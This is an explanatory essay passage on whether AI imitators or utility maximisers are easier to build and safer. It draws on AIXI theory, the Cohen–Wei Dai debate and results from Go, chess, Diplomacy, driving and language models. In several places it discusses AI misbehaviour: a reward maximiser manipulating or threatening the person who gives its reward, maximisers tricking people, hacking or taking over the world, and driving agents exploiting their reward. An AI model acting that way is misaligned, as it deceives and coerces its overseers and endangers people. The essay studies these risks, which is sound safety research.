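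The same data suggest that the floor is hard to locate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of about 17% a year in the second. At the end of 2025 the models still had much to learn about the code, although someone looking at the curve then might have concluded that they had learned nearly everything predictable in it.

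People disagree about the cause of the drop. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the results of two years of delayed research probably arrived all at once, and OpenAI also attributes the drop mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. Either explanation would mean the code contained patterns that earlier models had missed. The drop might also be partly a measurement artefact, since the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

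How well a model predicts code is a poor guide to how well it predicts human choices. The next line of a program depends largely on what will work, so a model can lower its loss by becoming a better programmer, without learning anything about the people who wrote the code. But when a shopper chooses between two stamps, there is often no right answer to work out. On Psych-201, newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but training them to reason made their predictions slightly worse.

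Skills that people rarely use, like rare actions, have little effect on average loss, so the average doesn't show whether an imitator has learned them. If the loss in the forgery example fell by 0.0065, the imitator might have learned to spot forgeries, or it might have become slightly better at guessing the next click.

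## In theory, which is easier to build?

A very accurate imitator may need general intelligence, but so would a maximiser able to outwit every stamp dealer on the internet. Which is easier to build therefore depends on what else each one needs. Theorists have studied this using idealised systems with unlimited computing power, which let them consider separately how hard each design is to specify, train and run.

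### One line of mathematics

The best-known ideal maximiser is AIXI. Hay's device came with a model of the universe already inside it, whereas AIXI has to learn one. At each step it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing the action at step k on one line. Without the labels under each symbol, it is:

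aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be running AIXI's surroundings, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far. Shorter programs get more weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 as much. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from now until the final step, m. The alternating maxima and sums average over what might happen after each action, assuming that AIXI will keep choosing the best action available.

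A builder could make AIXI collect stamps by setting its reward to the number of stamps that arrive. Strictly speaking, AIXI would maximise the reward, not the stamps. Hutter mentions that such an agent might manipulate or threaten the teacher who gives the reward.

Ideal rationality has a simple formula, AIXI, while Hutter expects a model of human intelligence to be "messy". But nobody can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can compute even a policy guaranteed to come within a fixed margin of the best one. They give a procedure whose answers eventually settle on a near-optimal policy, but the user can't tell when this has happened. Human behaviour, however complicated, comes from a brain, so we know that a finite machine can produce it.

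This compares an ideal maximiser with a real person, which isn't quite fair, because an ideal imitator can also be written on one line. Cohen's Bayesian imitator already averages over programs, and it could weight them by length, as AIXI does. It would then be a case of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI applies to its surroundings. Like AIXI, Solomonoff induction can't be computed exactly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI as extending this passive kind of prediction to agents that act. The ideal imitator is roughly AIXI's formula without the rewards and the maxima. All the messy detail about people comes from the recordings, so the builder doesn't have to write it down.

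Calculating the maxima takes a lot of computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking twenty steps ahead means considering 10^40 sequences. An imitator with the same options calculates ten probabilities and draws an action. Cohen similarly pointed out that planning slows an AI down, and that planning against an opponent is, in the worst case, believed to be far beyond any efficient algorithm. Shortcuts can help a great deal, though. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also points to recent work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's difficult computation. In that case the two ideal systems share most of their machinery and differ mainly in what the predictor has to learn.

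AIXI's formula also leaves open the choice of programming language. The length of a program depends on the language, so its weight does too, and a bad choice can ruin the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an AIXI that starts out almost certain that departing from some fixed policy will bring it zero reward forever. It never tries anything else, so it never finds out that this belief is wrong.

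### A smaller target?

Wei Dai and Cohen argued about learning to imitate people in 2019, in the same discussion as the household scheme. Cohen hoped that a careful team could run many imitated people and use them to stop anyone else from launching a dangerous maximiser. This would require building the imitators before anyone could build such a maximiser, and Wei Dai doubted that would happen.

Wei Dai first argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than human-level AI in general, because many different minds could do a person's job but very few would do it the way that person does. Building such an imitation should therefore take more computing power and more research. It also needs more specialised and more expensive data, since someone has to record people at work. Wei Dai was less sure that a finished imitator would cost more to run, but pointed out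 that having to match a person leaves less room to make it efficient.

Cohen thought an imitator and a utility maximiser were about equally hard to build. A maximiser has to model people because they are part of the world. An imitator of a household has to model what its members believe about the world, because they act on those beliefs. The maximiser, however, has to plan as well as model the world.

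Wei Dai answered that general AI is likely to come from a crude method, such as evolution or the gradual adjustment of a neural network, which uses an enormous amount of computing power to produce a much cleverer learner. The crude method needs no data about people, and the learner can then find out about them from fairly little data. Building an imitator would instead mean using the crude method itself to learn how people act, which would take far more recordings of them.

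Cohen replied that this compared an agent that had not yet learned about the world with a predictor already trained on people. If a crude method can produce a clever agent that learns quickly, it can also produce a clever predictor that learns quickly, which the builder can then train on recordings of people. Cohen even thought a general predictor was easier to find than an agent, because mimicry is much more common in nature than intelligence and an intelligent agent needs a predictor anyway.

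Cohen's reply has held up fairly well on data. Centaur is a general language model fine-tuned on human choices, which is roughly the approach the reply describes. The reply is weaker against the argument about target size. A clever predictor still has to closely match the people it copies, and how closely depends on what "accurate enough to be safe" means, which neither side defined.

### How much of a person matters?

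Wei Dai also argued that imitation wastes effort. A maximiser can model people as coarsely as its task allows, and a chess program needn't model them at all. An imitator has to reproduce a particular person's usual mistakes, or the way a picture brings back a memory and changes a decision, even if none of this matters for the job. The builder can't leave these details out, because nobody knows in advance which parts of a mind are safe to simplify. Wei Dai thought this might be why reinforcement learning reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation did.

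According to Cohen, a maximiser wastes more predictions than an imitator. An imitator has to predict only what people do in situations they actually meet. If the household receives a video and is asked whether anything in it looks suspicious, the imitator has to predict the answer, but not what the same people would do if they were put in charge of an espionage service. A maximiser may have to predict that too, because it has to predict how people would react to every plan it considers, including those it rejects. With 1,000 plans that each involve 50 people, it needs 50,000 predictions, nearly all about things that will never happen.

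Cohen expected an imperfect imitator to get people's quirks wrong before it got anything important wrong, because the task and the usual human way of doing it determine most of what a person does. A maximiser that deals with people would also have to learn any bias strong enough to show up in routine work. In video games, an AI that trains against copies of itself can use its own policy to model the other players, but it loses this advantage when those players don't resemble it. Cohen granted that there was some effect of the kind Wei Dai described but thought it was small.

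The forgery example suggests it may not be small. An imitator of the expert has to learn the clicks as well as the verdicts. Only the verdicts affect how many genuine stamps come in, so a maximiser trained on that number does not need to learn the clicks.

The two came closer to agreeing once they distinguished between tasks. Cohen accepted that reinforcement learning needs far less data and intelligence than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving, which takes only a rough model of other people except in rare situations. Cohen argued that taking over the world is different because the AI would have to predict how people would reason about its moves and what would make them suspicious, so it would have to model human intelligence, just as an imitator does. Wei Dai granted this for the sake of argument, but still thought that an AI might find a way to kill everyone without understanding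 them well. Wei Dai added that a dangerous maximiser needs to know little about human values beyond the fact that people would oppose its plans, whereas a safe imitator has to get those values right. Cohen replied that moderate errors about values would do little harm.

### First h steps, then d more

Wei Dai suggested comparing the imitator with a version of AIXI that considers only the same kinds of program. Suppose both systems try to trick a particular person into giving away a password. AIXI models the victim directly and can test any number of messages on its model. The imitator models a demonstrator, who has only a vague idea of what the victim is like. Even if each system could model one human perfectly, AIXI would be much better at the trick.

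Cohen agreed, but said what mattered was which system would be ready first. Let h be the number of steps AIXI needs to learn to predict human behaviour, and h + d the number it needs before it can take over the world. An imitator that learns the same way also needs about h steps, after which it can trick people as well as a person can. Cohen guessed that d is much smaller than h, because the bottleneck for both systems is learning to predict people, especially in politics and strategy.

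If h is a million and d is ten thousand, the imitator is ready after 1,000,000 steps and the maximiser becomes dangerous after 1,010,000. The imitator's lead is only 1%, so a small d works against Cohen's plan. When Wei Dai asked why the plan depended on d being small, Cohen admitted that it didn't. The plan requires d to be above zero and the careful team to have more computing power than its rivals. With twice a rival's computing power, the team would finish its imitator in slightly less than half the time the rival needed to build a dangerous maximiser.

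Nobody has proved any of this. The estimate assumes that an AI can't become dangerous until it predicts people about as well as an imitator does, which Wei Dai doubted. If a maximiser can do serious harm with a crude model of people, d is negative and the maximiser comes first. But an AIXI with the bad starting weights described above might never become dangerous. Also, h may differ between the two systems, because the imitator learns from recordings of households and AIXI learns from its own interactions with the world.

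Wei Dai also argued that a maximiser can be useful in jobs that don't involve people even if it is very bad at predicting them. Its owners could start earning money early and spend the profits on more computers while the careful team was still training its imitator. Cohen conceded the point.

### One inside the other

Both sides of this argument rely on each system containing part of the other. A stamp maximiser that deals with sellers has to predict them, and a system that copies someone who plans has to plan. The predictor inside the maximiser and the planner inside the copy differ a good deal in size.

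Suppose the maximiser has £120 and has to make all its offers at once. Dealers accept £30 for a stamp half the time and £40 nine times in ten. Four offers of £30 would bring in two stamps on average, and three offers of £40 would bring in 2.7. The maximiser will choose correctly if it estimates the chance that dealers accept £40 at anything above two-thirds, so an estimate of 0.7 is good enough. An imitator with the same estimate would have a KL divergence of 0.12 from the dealers, nearly three times that of the slightly wrong imitator in the first section. It would also have to learn how dealers phrase their replies, which the maximiser can ignore.

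So the maximiser contains a rough predictor of people, which is accurate only where accuracy affects the score. But that predictor has to cover offers that no buyer has ever made.

In theory, a maximiser can also contain a complete predictor. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* outlines how AIXI can formally solve problems of pure prediction, so a builder would expect it to become good at predicting a person's actions if it were rewarded for doing so. However, Hutter reports proofs of only weak and limited results on how well AIXI predicts when it is rewarded for correct predictions.

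An imitator contains as much planning as the people it copies. If a collector thinks three bids ahead, the imitator has to reach the same bids, and on unfamiliar auctions it probably has to plan three bids ahead too. It doesn't have to plan any further, but it does have to plan with the collector's beliefs, even false ones. Cohen saw this as the purpose of imitating people, who are weak, cautious and rather lazy optimisers. Another participant in the discussion objected that unlimited planning is presumably simpler to describe than human planning, with its shortcuts and limits. If so, the planner inside an accurate imitator needs a longer description than the one inside a maximiser, even though it does less planning.

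Wei Dai suggested combining the two designs. The people being imitated could test their plans on a general predictor, which would make up for their poor knowledge of, say, the person whose password they want. Cohen had no objection and said the household could have a second computer running a predictor trained on other things. But someone would have to build that predictor, and an imitator that relies on a model of the world loses much of the advantage of having less to learn.

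### Stamps, or what the collector wants

So far the maximiser has had a goal that is easy to write down, the number of stamps. The collector really wants something more like a good collection, honestly acquired, at a price the household can afford. Nobody knows how to write that down, so researchers have tried to have machines infer a person's goals from their behaviour, which they call inverse reinforcement learning.

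Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle what the goals are. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. All the person's biases and mistakes belong to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour. Here are four explanations of a collector who goes to a stamp fair every Saturday:

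| What the collector wants | How the collector chooses |
|---|---|
| More stamps | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Fewer stamps | By acting as if the goal were the exact opposite |
| Nothing | By doing the same things whatever the goal is |
| To do exactly what the collector does | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |

All four predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so more watching can't separate them. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since the planner might ignore it. A machine that wrongly believed the second explanation would start getting rid of the collector's stamps. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about the score a machine loses by not following the best policy. Whatever policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

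Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. A program for the second explanation is barely longer than one for the first, because it only has to reverse the goal and then reverse it again. The last two are among the shortest possible, since a program can construct either of them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the size of every bias. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

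They conclude that a builder has to add assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that no observation can supply these. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, since they often agree about what others want. Asking the collector is not a reliable alternative, because people's accounts of their own values change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

An imitator needs none of these assumptions. The proof assumes that the machine already predicts the person perfectly, which is all an imitator has to do. It doesn't have to choose among the four explanations, because they all lead to the same actions. A stamp counter may well be easier to build than an imitator, but a machine that reliably maximises what people want needs more than the ability to predict their actions perfectly.

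Real imitators have to handle situations they have no recordings of, where different explanations of the same behaviour can predict different actions. If the fair closes, a collector who wants stamps will look for them elsewhere, while one who acts from pure habit may still turn up at the locked hall. An imitator without recordings of a closed fair can't distinguish the two, but one recording of what the collector does when it is closed would be enough. No recording could distinguish someone who wants stamps from someone who wants to avoid them but always does the opposite of what they want.

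But an imitator lacks the advantages of having a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function when a machine has to do better than people or work in new surroundings. A goal is also usually much shorter to describe than the behaviour it leads to, and long-range planning is often hard to imitate without knowing the plan's purpose.

### A copy that goes on learning

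A recording shows what people could do at the time, but people also improve. A beginner who can't recognise a forged stamp may be an expert after ten years of handling stamps. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that copying people's recorded behaviour won't copy their ability to improve.

A deep Q network is a program that learns Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as it plays. Suppose an imitator watches one improve from random play over a million steps, and engineers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play. Over the next ten million moves, the original would keep improving and discover strategies the imitator never saw. Byrnes doesn't expect the imitator to do the same, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes with its own weights fixed,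 using only the temporary activity inside its network.

This limit applies to real imitators but not to ideal ones. Solomonoff induction covers every program, including the deep Q network's learning program, and Byrnes agrees that it would eventually find that program. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can only reach the weights that imitate the deep Q network most closely.

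In a separate online exchange, Byrnes proposed a test of the argument. AlphaZero teaches itself chess by playing against itself. Engineers would record its progress from scratch to a rating of 2500, grandmaster level, and train an imitator on the record. The imitator, with its weights frozen, would then have to continue improving by itself to 3500, a rating at which a player should score about 99.7% against one rated 2500. Byrnes was confident that it would fail, and sees a person's progress from confusion to expertise over months or years as the same kind of process. A language model, Byrnes says, can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate how Joe learned the mathematics, at least not well enough to go on to learn a field that is missing from its training data.

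If Byrnes is right, the maximiser is easier to build for a task that takes years of learning, because its builder can write the learning rule into the program and leave it running. A maximiser also doesn't need anyone to demonstrate the task. If nobody had ever played Go, there would have been nothing to imitate, but AlphaZero could still have learned the game.

The other researcher in the exchange agreed that current imitators would fail the chess test, but expected future ones to pass if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero. Language models already adapt, to a limited extent, to what they read earlier in a session. The natural way to extend this ability is to train on much longer sequences with the same objective. To predict what Joe does in the tenth year of a recording, an imitator must account for what he learned in the first nine, so training would push it towards learning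 as Joe does. Byrnes accepted that imitation could in principle pick out Joe's way of learning from a family of learning methods that included it. The practical objection is that trying out many large learning systems takes far more compute than running one.

Other readers suggested that a language model could write notes for itself. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model trained on data with no linear algebra is given a shelf of textbooks on the subject. Each time the model produces a word, it processes the textbooks and its own notes again with the same frozen weights, so if the textbooks make no sense to it, the notes won't either. One reader answered that a good note can carry the result of one long chain of steps back to the start of the next, so understanding could build up gradually, though nobody had run the experiment.

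Genewein and colleagues argue that training large predictors on ever more data could in principle approach the ideal predictor, but they also report that today's models are still clearly limited in continual learning and very long tasks. They also mention that AI systems have produced new mathematics, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. These results show how far current systems can get, but they don't test a claim about pure imitation if reinforcement learning also shaped those systems.

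A reader of Byrnes's post ran a more direct but very small test, training a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, to imitate a simple rule for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The recordings were 50 steps long, and the network kept learning successfully until step 100. The rule requires tracking only a few numbers, far less than a person learning a trade has to remember. For harder cases, Byrnes proposes stopping the recording while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the imitator surpasses the best play it has seen. If it doesn't, it may have copied the teacher's discoveries without learning how to make its own.

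## What happened when both were built for the same task?

Researchers have built both imitators and maximisers for several tasks, including board games, driving and writing text. These maximisers are much narrower than Hay's device, because their goal is to win a game or reach a destination and their model of the world covers little else. But the results show how much data each design needed and how well it did, which couldn't be determined from theory alone.

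### Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind trained the first version of its program AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts. It then improved the program with reinforcement learning and added a search that looks ahead by trying promising moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

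*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started by playing random moves against itself. For each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by a neural network, and this search usually found better moves than the network alone. The team trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The training used log loss, as behaviour cloning does, but the demonstrator was the program's own search. As the network improved, the search also improved and gave the network better moves to copy.

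The team also trained a network with the same structure to predict human moves. On professional games, its first choice matched the player's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

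The imitator was therefore better at predicting people but worse at Go. Its lead in prediction was small, presumably because strong players often agree on the best move however they learned the game. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human corner sequences and later tended to play new ones instead. According to the paper's table of errors, it also predicted the winners of professional games better than the human-trained network did, although a sentence in the text contradicts this.

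A larger version, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it used its network alone and 5,185 when it also planned by search. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The larger version also beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm with human games and hand-designed features, by 89 games to 11. So a program didn't need human games to become the best in the world. The match doesn't show that human games made AlphaGo Master weaker, since the hand-designed features may also have made a difference.

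### Chess

In chess, the maximiser came more than twenty years before the model of human play. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) says that computers had definitively passed human level by 2005. The paper presents Maia, the first program to model human play across skill levels. This order fits Wei Dai's remark that game-playing agents arrived before human copies, but human models may have come later partly because most researchers were trying to build programs that won.

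Maia is based on Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, with two main changes. The researchers trained it on human games from the website Lichess and removed the search. They made nine versions, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and trained each on 12 million games. The best version matched 52.9% of human moves, compared with at most 46% for Leela and between 33% and 41% for the engine Stockfish.

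Limiting how far ahead a chess engine looks, as many chess sites do, weakens it but doesn't make it play like a weak person. Among versions of Stockfish, the strongest were best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each version of Maia did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

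*Maia-2*, a 2024 successor, replaced the separate versions with a single model that uses both players' ratings. The newest figures come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which tested several programs on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games. The original Maia matched 51.6% of the players' moves, Maia-2 52.0%, and the general language model GPT-3.5 53.7%. The previous best program, Allie, matched 55.9%, and the new Maia-3 matched 57.1%. As with shoppers, nobody knows what a perfect predictor would score.

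Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on an engine's games against itself. This network raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points, enough to score about 64% against the old version, and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design can therefore be used to imitate people or to play as well as possible, depending on whose games it is trained on.

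The amounts of data are also comparable. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. The same number of human games produced a version of Maia that predicted about half of people's moves. People had already played Maia's games, while Leela has to generate its own, which typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation takes more computation.

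Adding search can make a model better or worse at predicting people's moves. Ordinary search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, because it found good moves that people miss. Allie's search, which adapts to human play, raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Unlike in Go and chess, where the other player is only an opponent, a player can hardly win without temporary allies. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to work out one another's intentions from their moves.

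In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck. In the full game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% that seven equally good players would average. But one SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA scored only 1.1%.

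DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself. In Diplomacy, a player who supports an ally's attack must name the exact attack the ally orders. Two allies may have several equally good attacks, and any of them works if both expect it. Self-play won't necessarily lead to the choices people make, or even to the same choices each time. When the researchers trained DORA again from a different random start, a single copy of one version scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other.

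The number of players is probably not the explanation, since self-play has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players don't need allies. Human data made a large difference. An agent that started from human games and kept using a model of human play to suggest moves during training scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

The company's next agent, Diplodocus, looked for high-scoring moves but was penalised for straying from a model of human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six humans. Among the 43 players with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. BRBot, which had learned the best response to a pure imitator,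 came sixth with 23%. DORA came 32nd with 13%.

The scores have standard errors of about four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. No pure imitator took part, but in separate games between programs, an older imitator scored 6% and Diplodocus scored 28% to 29%. Some of that gap comes from the imitator's different network.

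Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent that began by imitating human play drifted away from it during self-play unless it was constrained to stay close to it. One version of Diplodocus improved its score while still predicting people well. Bakhtin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which planning, when kept close to an imitator, predicted people's moves at least as well as the imitator did. This agrees with the result from Allie.

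Since then, researchers have turned to language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned one for the no-press game and tested it against Cicero, Meta's later Diplomacy agent. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary language models can play the version with negotiation without special training, and that larger ones play best. These experiments measured how the models did against other programs, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would cooperate with people.

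### Driving

Drivers also depend on one another's habits. Imitation became the dominant way to train self-driving systems, but it needs a great many recordings, and small errors build up. Some teams therefore added reinforcement learning, though they still relied mainly on human data. In 2025, a system called Gigaflow learned robust driving by self-play alone, but its designers had to tune nine parts of the reward by hand to make it drive naturally.

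Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, compared two self-play systems with an imitator in simulated driving. The first self-play system received only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. The second received the same reward but was also penalised for departing from a small model that the researchers had trained by behaviour cloning. The imitator, SMART, was trained on recordings and then trained further in simulation to stay close to them. The realism score measures how closely the simulated cars' movements resemble those of recorded drivers.

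| System | Human driving used | At-fault crashes among recorded drivers | Crashes among its own copies | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.755 |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with a human model | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.725 |

The imitator drove most like a person but was not the safest. Half an hour of recordings cut the self-play system's at-fault crashes by two-thirds, whereas SMART caused crashes in 12.5% of tests when trained on only that much. The self-play systems made up for the missing recordings with about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They also needed real road maps, starting positions and destinations, which came from the same dataset as the recordings.

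The driving system trained by self-play alone finished its trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the version with a human model, because the training gave less weight to later rewards. Of its at-fault crashes, 23.3% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for the other version. Self-play training didn't include the information that arriving a few seconds later is fine, and a small sample of human driving supplied most of it.

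The recorded drivers in these tests couldn't react to the car, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would apply to real roads. On the 200 hardest scenes, even the best systems caused crashes in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

Other recent work also supports combining the two methods. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large model of human driving to reward self-play systems for acting like people, and reported results competitive with the best imitators. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes systems trained without human driving data to drive in Tartu, Estonia. They handled junctions without collisions in constructed tests, but ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars to give way. In *DriveZero* (2026), training a system against copies of itself gave no consistent advantage over training it alone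 among recorded and rule-following cars.

### Language models

Developers of language models use both methods, first imitation, through pretraining on human text, and then reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero could skip imitation because even a game of Go between random players ends with a winner. A language model that picked at random from 50,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts, so it would practically never earn a reward to learn from.

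Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied pretraining and reinforcement learning in models small enough to train many times. They pretrained language models on human chess games, trained them on written-out lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining also made models improve faster during reinforcement learning.

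The best share of computing power to use for reinforcement learning depended on the total available. For a model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% as the total increased. Reinforcement learning mainly made the models more reliable. They solved more puzzles on the first attempt, but for the larger models the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made correct moves more likely when the model had almost never chosen them, and sometimes made wrong moves more likely.

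Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that later training can only bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining. An experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports this. After reinforcement learning, a model solved 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong, but the original model could solve them all within 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from formatting answers correctly, although longer training also modestly improved the reasoning.

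An ability that shows up within 64 attempts may still be of little use. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but someone who asks once will usually get a wrong answer. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95%, that is a new ability for most users, even if the model could already produce the solution occasionally.

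*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may explain why the results conflict. In its experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities that the original model didn't show even in 128 attempts, but only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. When pretraining had covered a task well, reinforcement learning had little left to add.

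Nobody has measured how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute to the abilities of the largest models. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that Grok 4, and possibly GPT-5, used almost as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That is an informal guess, and it doesn't show how much ability came from each stage. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggests that reinforcement learning now contributes a great deal.

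Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models reason at length before answering. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate. Progress did not speed up on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. As of 2026, imitation gives a model its broad starting ability, and reinforcement learning adds the most where a computer can check the answer.

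### What decided the outcome

Maximisers that used no human data did best on tasks where a computer could simulate the whole task and score success with little computation, and where nobody else had to cooperate. When any of these conditions was missing, the best systems also used human data.

| Task | Cheap score? | Can a computer simulate it? | Must others cooperate? | What performed best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
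| Go | Yes | Fully | No | Self-play with search |
| Chess | Yes | Fully | No | Engines that search |
| No-press Diplomacy | Yes | The rules, but not the people | Yes | Planning held close to human play |
| Driving | Crashes yes, manners no | Roads well, people roughly | Yes | Self-play with some human data |
| Language tasks | Only for some, such as mathematics | Partly | Often | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |

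Diplomacy provides the best evidence that other people matter, because DORA excelled at the two-player version and struggled in the full game. The evidence for the other two factors is weaker because the tasks differ in many ways. The last column covers only performance, not how closely the systems matched people. In Go, chess and the driving tests, the systems that matched people best had learned mainly from human records.

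Stamp collecting is easy to score but has no good simulator, because the stamp market consists mostly of people. A builder would need good imitators of dealers before a maximiser could practise on simulated ones. If the maximiser practised on copies of itself, it might learn ways of bargaining that real dealers don't recognise, as DORA learned alliances that people don't form. For honest buying, the builder would probably do best to start with a model of how people buy and sell, then add reinforcement learning.

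A program can learn to spot fakes without copying an expert, because its answers are easy to score against labelled forgeries. There is no such score for whether the owner would be proud of a collection, so the owner's past choices are a better guide there.

Hay's virus is more like Go than Diplomacy, because a program can practise breaking into copies of real software, a computer can check whether it succeeded, and the victims don't have to cooperate. If the pattern holds for hacking too, a maximiser could become good at stealing stamps before it learned to bargain for them.

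## Is a system that only imitates safe?

A utility maximiser can practise breaking into computers until it does so better than any person. The case for the safety of imitation is that an imitator doesn't practise, and releases a virus only as often as it predicts a person in its place would.

### The argument

Cohen and Hutter published their version of the case in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They ask whether an advanced system that has learned from recordings to imitate people might gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No person has ever gained such control, and very few people would accept extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation, easy to tell from a human. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to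 show that every step of the story is plausible.

The argument covers extinction but not fraud or theft, because people do commit those. It also doesn't cover commercial AI assistants, because developers train those with rewards too, as Cohen and colleagues point out in their work on reinforcement learning.

### How accurate does the copy have to be?

The argument assumes that the copy is accurate, and there are many reasons to doubt this. The most obvious involves rare actions. If an imitator has a one in 10,000 chance, with each action, of pressing a key that deletes the collector's inventory, it will press that key about a hundred times in a million actions.

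Taking control of humanity is different because it requires a long series of coordinated actions. If a plan has 200 steps and the imitator has an independent 1% chance of taking each one by mistake, it will carry out the whole plan about once in 10^400 attempts.

Other kinds of inaccuracy also tend to make an imitator incompetent. A robot whose small errors grow, as in the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues, may smash things without starting to scheme, and the robot in Arbital's essay on mimicry only knocks over its blocks.

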